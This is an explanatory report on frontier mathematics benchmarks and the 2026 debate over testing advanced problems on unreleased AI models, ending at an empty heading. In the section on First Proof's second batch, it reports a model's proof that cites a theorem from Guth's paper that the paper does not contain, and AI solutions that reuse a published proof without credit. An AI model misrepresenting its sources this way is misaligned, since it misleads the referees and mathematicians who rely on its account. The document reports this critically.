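# Frontier mathematics benchmarks and the testing of internal AI models

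## How hard mathematics problems are used to test AI models

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with fixed rules for running and scoring them, used to compare AI models. Developers (the companies that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publish benchmark scores when they launch a product. Evaluators test models they did not build; in mathematics they include the research group Epoch AI and a non-profit, First Proof. Mathematics suits this purpose because each step of an argument must follow exactly from the last, and because a computer can often check the result without human judgment. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, gives both reasons.

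During 2026 the hardest tests moved from exam questions to research, and many of the most striking results came from internal models, which a developer uses but has not released. Outsiders can use these models only with the developer's permission. In September 2026 a group of leading mathematicians asked developers to stop testing advanced problems on internal models, but OpenAI continued and explained why. The disagreement is partly about substance and partly due to people using "testing" to mean quite different activities.

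### Four kinds of test

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, is the usual example of a test whose problems each have a single checkable answer. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to its hundreds of original problems. Each answer is an exact integer or another definite object, such as a matrix, that a short program can compare with the stored solution. One published sample requires the solver to construct a polynomial of degree 19 that breaks into components in a specified way. The writers aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. Grading takes little effort, but the program checks only the answer, so a model that reaches the right one by bad reasoning still gets the mark. The stored answer can also be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated at launch that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that by June 2026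 Epoch AI had revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the set.

The problems in First Proof require proofs, which specialists have to read. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) released the first ten in February 2026, with the answers encrypted until the 13th. One concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A set of points is ε-light if, for every assignment of numbers to the graph's points, the squared differences along edges inside the set add up to at most ε times the total along all edges. The problem is to determine whether there is a positive constant c such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every graph contains an ε-light set with at least a fraction cε of its points.

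That first batch had no formal grading. For the second, reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had thirty referees review 39 anonymous AI solutions much as they would review journal submissions. At least two referees judged each solution, on a scale from "essentially flawless" through minor and major revisions to rejection. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Such refereeing can catch a proof that gives the routine steps in detail but is vague about the hard one, a fault the referees found repeatedly. It is also slow and partly subjective, and must be repeated for every new system.

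Contests are the oldest of these tests to have become too easy for leading AI models. On the 2024 problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly examination for high-school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points, the equivalent of a silver medal. Experts had first translated the problems into the formal languages that the two systems needed (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*), so the result is not directly comparable with a student's. By 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI handled high-school mathematics with ease. According to Research in Poland (2025), this is why Tier 4 of FrontierMath was created, a set of 50 much harder problems from about 30 contributors.

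An open problem is a question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. There is no known solution to compare an answer with, so a person or a program has to check the proof itself. One example is a problem from 1931 that the mathematician Paul Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n different whole numbers, none larger than N, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set with N equal to 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In tests described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture.

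In that case, a computer checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. Jiang and colleagues note that such a check establishes only that the formal statement follows from the stated axioms. People still have to judge whether the formal statement captures the original question and whether the result is new. Translating a proof into Lean can also take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages long and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from a deep known theorem that Lean's library lacked.

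Checking a Lean proof is fast once the proof exists. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. Within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines, and the Lean FRO, which develops the language, had certified both the statement and the proof in a joint declaration with the Mathlib Initiative (*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, 2026). Proofs in ordinary prose take longer because someone has to read them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026 came with a complete Lean certificate. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

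### What a score depends on

Contamination is the presence of a test's problems, answers or closely related material in a model's training data. In the simplest case, the model repeats a solution it was trained on. Contamination is harder to judge when the training data contains only related material. In First Proof's second batch, three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions reused that paper's terminology and labels without citing it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproduction to the recombination of known techniques, which mathematicians themselves count as research. Open problems have no complete published solution for a model to reproduce, but once somebody solves one, the proof can enter the training data of later models, and an evaluator then has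 to drop that problem from the comparison.

Data independence is a wider condition, which requires that neither the model nor the people tuning it have drawn on the test material. A model that never trained on any test problem can still fail this condition, for instance if its engineers chose between two versions by comparing their scores on the test. To protect data independence, evaluators also have to be careful how they use models themselves. First Proof's contributors could try candidate problems on an AI system only under zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store what a user sends. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so they did not try the problems on it beforehand.

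A holdout set is a set of problems withheld from a developer so that its model's score on them can be compared with its score on problems the developer has seen. If the model scores much higher on the problems the developer has seen, familiarity probably explains part of the gap. FrontierMath has a partial holdout set. Epoch AI gave OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the questions, all of their statements and solutions except for 50 randomly chosen solutions.

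Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that calls it repeatedly, checks its work and combines the results. In First Proof's third batch, GPT-6 Astra, tested directly, answered 7 of 10 problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that calls Astra and several other models, answered 9 correctly for $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret if the harness and budget aren't given, and comparing two models in different harnesses may show little about the models themselves.

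A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. This has happened repeatedly in mathematics. When FrontierMath appeared, leading models already scored above 90% on the older sets GSM8K and MATH, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the new one. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, using the word "saturates". In September 2026 Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Developers are running out of problems with known answers that are hard enough to test the best models, which pushes them towards the open problems that mathematicians care about most.

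### Four practices behind one phrase

"Testing on internal models" can mean any of the following.

- (a) A developer runs problems in private to steer development. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, the company says that it evaluates its models on open research problems while it is still building them. Outsiders may never hear the result.
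- (b) A developer publishes an unreleased model's benchmark score. The 98% for GPT-6 Astra is a mild case, since OpenAI published it on a day when only a limited set of organisations had the model and promised wider access within days.
- (c) A developer sets an unreleased model on open problems and announces what it solves. The ten results of August 2026 came from an internal version of Astra; all concerned problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the rates for an existing OpenAI model.
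- (d) An outside evaluator tests an unreleased model. Epoch AI gave a pre-release version of Astra one attempt at each of 68 open Erdős conjectures, in its own harness and with $300 per attempt. Astra settled two. Four other models, under the same rules, settled none.

The mathematicians who made the September request belong to AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of the group's nine members about an advisory board, and they chose to form an independent group instead. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large batch of results from an internal model, which is practice (c), and most of the detailed advice in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) concerns how to publish such results. The request is broader. The group asked developers to "stop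 testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", which also covers a private run under (a). The request does not clearly cover an evaluator's test under (d), because it is addressed to developers.

Twenty-five Fields medallists had made a different complaint earlier that month, in the declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to companies racing to solve major problems "as a benchmark" and neglecting human understanding. Their objection also concerns (c), but it presumably applies as much to public models as to internal ones.

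First Proof's rule that it will test only public models is about (d). The rule is meant for mathematicians who want to know what they can use, and it applies only to First Proof's own tests. It does not restrict what developers do in private. This position is easy to confuse with AGMAI's, especially because Nikhil Srivastava is both an organiser of First Proof and a member of AGMAI. Epoch AI accepts and practises (d), but complains that companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their results under (c).

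OpenAI's defence does not separate evaluating internal models on mathematics from announcing their results before release. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, OpenAI writes that it must keep evaluating internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists sooner. That is a reason to run the evaluations. It does not by itself explain why the company should announce hundreds of solved problems before anyone else can use the model, though OpenAI also says it is working to release it. The two practices are also hard to separate in fact. OpenAI says it found its disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture while evaluating an unreleased model, so an evaluation led to an announcement. A developer that gave up only the announcements would still have to decide what to do with the next such discovery.

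### Chronology, November 2024 to December 2026

- 8 November 2024: Epoch AI launches FrontierMath; no model solves more than 2% of it.
- September 2025: Research in Poland reports on FrontierMath's new Tier 4, with 50 problems.
- February 2026: First Proof publishes its first ten questions and, on the 13th, the answers.
- 11 May 2026: Epoch AI says that an AI-assisted review has flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems.
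- 20 May 2026: OpenAI announces that an unreleased model has disproved Erdős's distance conjecture.
- June 2026: Mathematicians publish the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which, by Scientific American's account, responds in part to commercial secrecy.
- June 2026: Epoch AI releases the corrected FrontierMath.
- 10 June 2026: First Proof reports its second batch; AI systems solve 7 of 10 problems between them.
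- 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes ten results from an internal version of Astra.
- 1 September 2026: Epoch AI announces FrontierMath Erdős, with a 3% score for the pre-release Astra.
- 8 September 2026: OpenAI releases a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.
- 11 September 2026: Twenty-five Fields medallists publish their declaration.
- 21 September 2026: AGMAI makes its existence public, the day before Hairer (2026) explained his membership in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*.
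- 22 September 2026: News appears that GPT-6 Astra has solved the last problem in FrontierMath Tier 4.
- 29 September 2026: AGMAI asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on internal models.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that its internal model attempted.
- 14 October 2026: First Proof reports its third batch; the best system solves 9 of 10 problems.
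- 20 November 2026: Alpöge releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and checked in Lean.
- December 2026: First Proof's fourth batch is a month away, with separate tests for open-weight models (those whose internals anyone can download) and for the leading closed ones.

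## The case against testing advanced problems on internal models

The objection to using internal models on advanced mathematics developed over eighteen days in September 2026. It began as a complaint about what AI companies value and became a request to stop this practice. Several arguments support the request, and some of them apply equally to publicly available models.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

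On 11 September, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". It came out of a week's discussion among them. Tao, one of the 25, regretted that they had no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden Declaration in June. According to Hairer, also one of the 25, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the September text by the 22nd of that month.

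The medallists argue that famous problems are valuable for the methods and understanding that come from solving them. In the past, anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new method. Other mathematicians then spent years giving talks, discussing the result and simplifying it, until a graduate student could read it in a textbook. A company that solves such a problem to demonstrate its model's ability gets the answer, but may skip everything that made it valuable. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. They also complain that companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new method or credit earlier work.

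The medallists think the technology could speed up real mathematical study, and they do not reject it. They never mention unreleased models, and a company could also race to solve problems with a product already on sale. They want mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently, but they do not ask for any specific action.

Tao's signature attracted notice because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now saw companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society".

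### From the declaration to the request

The advisory group AGMAI grew out of OpenAI's response to the declaration. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Only Hairer was also among the 25.

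The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides their legal, technical and communications help. Hairer says that nobody from a company takes part in their conversations and that they have signed nothing restricting what they may say, apart from confidentiality terms. Hairer acknowledges that nine people cannot represent the profession, that the companies can ignore them, and that company publicists will try to use whatever they say to the companies' advantage. But Hairer thinks mathematicians who refused to say how companies could do better would have little standing to complain afterwards.

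On the day AGMAI went public, OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. OpenAI wanted help handling this situation, and AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about it, asking what a responsible release would look like when a company says it has many results but gives no details. More than 600 people replied.

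In the opening paragraph of its document of 29 September, AGMAI asks developers to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. The recommendations informed by the survey come after this request. AGMAI says that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority. The survey asked about releasing results, so support for the recommendations does not necessarily extend to the request to stop testing. AGMAI does not claim that the request and the recommendations fit together neatly. It would prefer that companies did no such testing, but it offers guidance for those that do, including that they release significant results as soon as possible.

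AGMAI opposes this testing because the models "remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community", a reason it gives at the outset and returns to at the end. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026), a Spanish summary, describes a plea for equitable access so that world science does not divide into ranks. Capucci (2026), who welcomed the document on Mastodon, read it as saying that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to their best models. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the group either by stopping the tests or by opening the model to all mathematicians.

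### Using up good problems

Tao has called good mathematical problems a "non-renewable resource", according to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese report on how companies measure their models. Unanswered questions are easy to find, but few are both hard enough to be worth answering and approachable enough to make progress on, and a field may explore for years before it knows which ones are. If contamination spoils an ordinary benchmark, somebody can write new questions. But when a company uses an open problem as a benchmark, mathematicians lose the problem and the research that might have grown around it.

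Students have the most to lose. As the medallists point out, supervisors often choose a problem for the skills it will build. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, 정 (2026) reports that Um Sang-il of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science fears that people who attack problems in bulk and solve a few will cut down the field's seedlings and leave a wasteland. The low price of such attacks adds to the alarm. One of OpenAI's results from August concerned Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before any colouring of its links contains a given pattern, such as a triangle in a single colour. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin was struck most by how little the tokens had cost, and writes that the news "ruined my morning".

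How much a student loses depends on the problem's purpose. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, starting with the case of cubes. The attempt failed, but along the way Gowers noticed that taking the differences between successive nth powers, then the differences of those differences, and so on, eventually gives a constant, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. For example, the differences between the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and the differences between those are 2 and 2. Noticing this made later lessons on polynomials make much more sense.

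Gowers tells the story to support the medallists' point that people learn from problems they fail to solve. The story also weakens the argument from scarcity, because Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. The young Gowers didn't know that, and learned just as much. Doctoral students can still learn from a solved problem, but they can't get a new result to publish from it. That is a serious loss mainly because universities hire people based on new results.

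None of this depends on whether the model is public. Thousands of people with a public model may well get through a field's problems faster than one company does. Um also complains about papers by people with no mathematical training who used a language model to find a counterexample to some small problem, and those people were presumably using public products. If developers stopped testing internal models, many of the same problems would be solved soon after release instead. The delay would have some value to a student halfway through a thesis, as would the chance to be the person who gives the problem to the model once it is released.

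### A tool that only its owner can use

A mathematician working on the same problem as a developer's internal model cannot buy or borrow that model. *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?* (Hammersley, 2026) raises the issue of access inside companies using the example of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a map built from polynomials can be undone by another such map. Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5 and announced it in a tweet. Like many people who might have looked for one, Alpöge has a doctorate in mathematics, but he has also worked at Anthropic since 2024, with access to the company's most advanced models and tools.

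Releasing a model narrows this gap but does not close it. Gowers discloses early access to some OpenAI models, typically a few days before release, and free use of the Pro versions afterwards, but no payment. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a senior researcher affiliated with Lille University, by contrast has no professional AI account. In Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), Tumpach proposes that every mathematical paper state what resources its author had. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, tasmin argues that luck in one's choice of research area adds to the unfairness, because a model may prove one hard theorem and produce nonsense on an easier one.

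Even when a model is public, mathematicians with money and connections have better access to it. An internal model widens that gap, because outsiders can't buy access at any price. This part of the complaint applies only to internal models, and a developer could answer it either by giving mathematicians access or by not testing the model on advanced problems.

The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, goes further. The Next Web reports that it calls for governments to invest in public computing as an alternative to proprietary systems. "Proprietary" here naturally includes commercial products that anyone can pay for, whereas AGMAI uses the word for models that outsiders cannot use at all. A general release would therefore resolve AGMAI's complaint about access but not the declaration's objection to proprietary systems.

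### Problems solved in private

From 21 September to 6 October, anyone working on a long-standing open problem had reason to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it. According to AGMAI, the company had given no details of its results. Mathematicians therefore had no way to know whether to carry on and risk finishing second to an existing proof, rush something into print, or switch to another topic.

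Mathematicians have always kept some work from their rivals, but a human rival works on only a few problems at a time. OpenAI's announcement covered most areas of mathematics, so it left almost every mathematician unsure whether an internal model had already solved their problem. A public model creates less doubt because users can try their own problems on it, though they still can't tell whether someone else has already done so.

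Secrecy also leads to rumours. 정 quotes Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University, as retelling a story that OpenAI heard about a mathematician's work at a conference, solved the problem on an internal system and offered joint authorship, which the mathematician refused. Kwon had only heard the story and gave no names, so it is evidence of distrust but does not show that OpenAI did this.

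This argument does apply specifically to internal models, but stopping the tests goes further than it requires. A list of the solved problems, published on 21 September without proofs, would have removed most of the doubt that day. AGMAI's own principle of releasing results as soon as possible also supports publishing such a list. A promise to stop would also be hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see what a developer runs in private or whether it holds unpublished solutions.

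### Proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians are supposed to understand the argument of any paper they publish, check it themselves and answer for it. AGMAI calls this one of the field's most important norms and observes that a person can now obtain a proof from an AI system without being able to do any of these things.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding why a result is true matters even when the proof is correct, and even to people who care only about applications. People who lack the relevant understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong question. Mathematicians therefore cannot just give them the facts they ask for without explaining why those facts are true. A vast store of proved statements would be less useful than it looks, since somebody still has to know what to look for.

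AGMAI's remedy depends on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician does, they should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody does, the company should publish details of how the model produced the proof and help pay for people to make sense of it. Existing non-profit institutions would distribute the money so that the company does not direct the work.

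This is a weak reason for singling out internal models. Anyone with a subscription to a public model can post a proof they cannot follow, and then no company has a duty to fund the people who read it. Kwon's worry about education is also almost entirely about public models, since students are not getting their answers from internal ones. Kwon argues that students who can get an answer at once lose the practice of being stuck and the chance to see that a problem has several solutions. OpenAI's October release does differ, both in its volume and because readers could not question the model that had written the proofs.

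### Mathematics as advertising

Michael Harris of Columbia University, who co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main AI companies are in "a competition to the death" and use mathematics to attract the investment they need to survive it (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026). Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, were then moving towards stock market listings. Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) also describes the worry that uncritical reporting of company publicity gives the public a distorted idea of what mathematics is for.

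AGMAI urges companies not to treat results as "marketing vehicles" and refers to the "negative externalities" of doing so, meaning harms to people other than those who benefit. According to Huxiu, the company gets evidence of its model's ability while mathematicians have to check, tidy and explain the proofs.

Testing a public model works at least as well as advertising, since the audience can buy the model the same day. Some critics object to the product itself. In *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter to the mathematical community, Gualtieri (2026) accuses the leading American companies of seeking to privatise scientific inquiry and sell it back by subscription as "science-as-a-service". That complaint would grow if OpenAI released its internal model. Testing an internal model advertises something outsiders cannot try, which suits an audience of investors better than one of customers.

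The marketing argument also supports only part of AGMAI's request. The request covers running open problems in private and telling nobody, which is not advertising. A rule against announcing results before the model is available would match the complaint more closely.

### Mathematicians who disagree

Most of the published criticism concerns the medallists' premises rather than their request. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but declined to sign because the text treats problem-solving as merely a means to understanding. Some mathematicians see it that way, but others want above all to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. Twelve days later AGMAI, with Gowers as a member, asked developers to stop such testing. These positions are consistent, since someone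 who loves solving problems has good reason to resent a rival with a tool that nobody else can use.

András Juhász of Oxford responds directly to the scarcity argument in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Juhász says that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not preserve unsolved problems merely "to protect a familiar way of working". Juhász admits to fearing for mathematicians' jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse that fear with the purpose of research. Juhász wants to enlarge *public* mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries, so this argument does not defend keeping results private.

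Proofs and Prompts published two earlier replies together as *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on results no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen adds that if enough computing power can solve celebrated problems, that is itself a discovery. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding matters more than results. But universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them too. This criticism is persuasive, because much of what students could lose when a model solves their problem is credit, which universities could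 award differently.

Others prefer to cooperate with industry. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, among its top recommendations, which do not include a halt to testing. Jerome Buzzi, commenting under Hairer's post, doubted that advising companies was worth the effort, since they could easily have hired academics if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

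OpenAI published its results a week after AGMAI's request. The next day the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which a group of concerned mathematicians launched in September, accused the company of ignoring the central premise of the advice it had sought. AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. AGMAI appears to have made no public reply to the release or to its critics. It said from the start that it has no decision-making power at any company, so refusing to cooperate, as AHM proposes, is one of the few ways mathematicians can still put pressure on these companies.

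## The case for independent tests of public models only

The mathematicians who run First Proof cooperate with AI companies and accept their donations, but they test only publicly available models. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard adopted this rule for their second batch of problems in the spring of 2026, months before AGMAI made its request. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that they turned down offers to test the most advanced internal models.

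### Why the organisers refused

Participants ran their own systems on First Proof's first batch in February. The organisers often could not tell how much of a solution an AI system had found alone and how much it had found with a mathematician's prompting. They decided to run every later test themselves to have what Abouzaid and colleagues call "total clarity about prompts and human interaction".

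They also promised to publish the full record of each test, including the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the costs, the logs and the source code of every harness. A mathematician who doubts a score can read the solution or pay to rerun the same code. Gilbert, a mathematician who helped prepare the problems and wrote about it in *First Proof, Second Proof*, says the organisers needed to know that "the public could do this and at what cost".

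Their other reason is that tests of public models are more useful. Williams said in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that a public service for the community has to test publicly available models. A mathematician deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT learns little from the score of a model that is not on sale.

This second reason justifies the rule better. With the developer's permission, an evaluator can run its own test of an unreleased model, as Epoch AI did with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, and could also publish the logs. But readers still could not repeat the run or use the model.

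Even the cost of such a test is hard to establish. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI tested it, so Epoch AI's software counted spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report that attempts meant to stop at $300 had cost between $545 and $572. They had to leave one disproof out of Astra's score because it had cost $405.

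A public model may still be too expensive for many mathematicians. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the models are available to mathematicians "given sufficient funding".

### How the second batch worked

The organisers asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but never made public. Each proof had to involve a non-standard insight and fit on eight pages, up from five in February. Contributors also wrote a statement in advance about what was new in their argument, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. They promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September.

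In late April the contributors tried roughly 20 candidate problems on leading public models, with a 30-minute limit and zero data retention. The organisers dropped two candidates because a model had found a published result from which the answer followed quickly. No model solved any of the ten problems that made the final list. Because the organisers screened for problems that would resist a standard approach, the final scores do not measure how much everyday research an AI can do.

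An AI system had to meet five conditions to enter:

1. It had to consist of code that called publicly available models, meaning models that any member of the public could use on 28 May 2026.
2. It had to take in the ten problems, work on them without further human input and return its answers within 24 hours.
3. It had to record how many tokens (the units of text by which developers charge) it used, though it could use as many as it liked.
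4. Its makers had to let First Proof publish all its output, logs and code on 10 June.
5. It had to perform about as well as the best public models of May 2026 did with a single prompt.

A company could enter a public model with only a prompt. However, the fourth condition ruled out any company that wanted to keep its harness secret, even if the harness used a model already on sale.

Between 28 May and 1 June, First Proof ran each system on a new cloud machine that it controlled. The software could use the internet to call models and fetch papers, but only First Proof's operator could connect to the machine from outside. When a run finished or reached the 24-hour limit, First Proof collected the output and shut the machine down.

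The thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. To hide which system had written a solution, the organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. The four grades had these meanings:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements were about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution had a few errors that were easy to correct.
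- **Major revisions:** the strategy might work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

The top two grades counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions decided whether a solution passed. The organisers told unsure referees to imagine a mathematician from the right field repairing the error. If they would trust the repair without checking it, the solution needed only minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least that grade, however badly it was written or referenced. A pass therefore did not mean that a journal would have accepted the solution. The solutions that adapted a published proof in discrete geometry without proper credit passed, although the organisers thought a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately if a human had submitted it.

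### Results of the second batch

Four systems entered. They produced 39 solutions rather than 40, because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers left ProofCouncil without an answer to a problem about lattices. The editors combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each solution, with these totals:

| System | Developer | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
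| Moonshot | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seventeen solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. For two more problems, the best solution needed major revisions. Every system failed on a metric geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT. Three of the four systems relied mainly on the same OpenAI model, so the batch gave much less information about other companies' models. Momus had technical faults during its run, which may have lowered its score.

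How long a problem had taken its contributors was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on the lattice problem, yet ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless solution for $11. Guth's problem had taken about two weeks, at a third of his working time. ChatGPT's claimed proof cited a theorem equivalent to the problem itself from an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made some progress on the same problem, at a cost of $951, but reported that it had not proved the main result. Williams suspects that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature.

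A solution could also pass without fully answering the question. One problem concerned independent coin tosses that each come up heads with probability p. Each toss has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task was to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The contributors had proved this for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it might hold up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p equal to 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this solution and considered part of it new, although neither the contributors nor ProofCouncil had fully answered the question.

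### The third batch

First Proof kept the public-models rule, the single run and the 24-hour limit for its third batch, and tested five systems between 2 and 5 October. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that the correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. A missing answer scored zero. Wrong proofs had carried no penalty in June. First Proof introduced the negative scores to encourage systems to leave a problem blank instead of submitting a wrong proof, which experts then have to spend hours reading. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting an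 answer raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

ProofCouncil solved the most problems, with 9, and GPT-6 Astra solved 7 with a single prompt for each. The ProofCouncil run cost $1,888 and the Astra run cost $36, both far less than their counterparts in June. MerLean, another academic harness that uses Astra, solved only 4, so adding a harness does not always help. Anthropic entered for the first time, with Siege, a harness for its public model Claude Opus 5.5. Siege left 5 problems blank and solved 3 of the other 5.

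The fifth system, Humanize, solved none, at a cost of about $2,000. It used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind the frontier. In May, Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months across general benchmarks. One harness around one model is weak evidence of the size of that gap, and First Proof plans to examine how open-weight systems fail in its next batch. The result is still discouraging for mathematicians who want independence from AI companies, because open-weight models are the only ones they can download and run.

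Correct proofs still had other faults. The referees found the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

### Comparing the two batches

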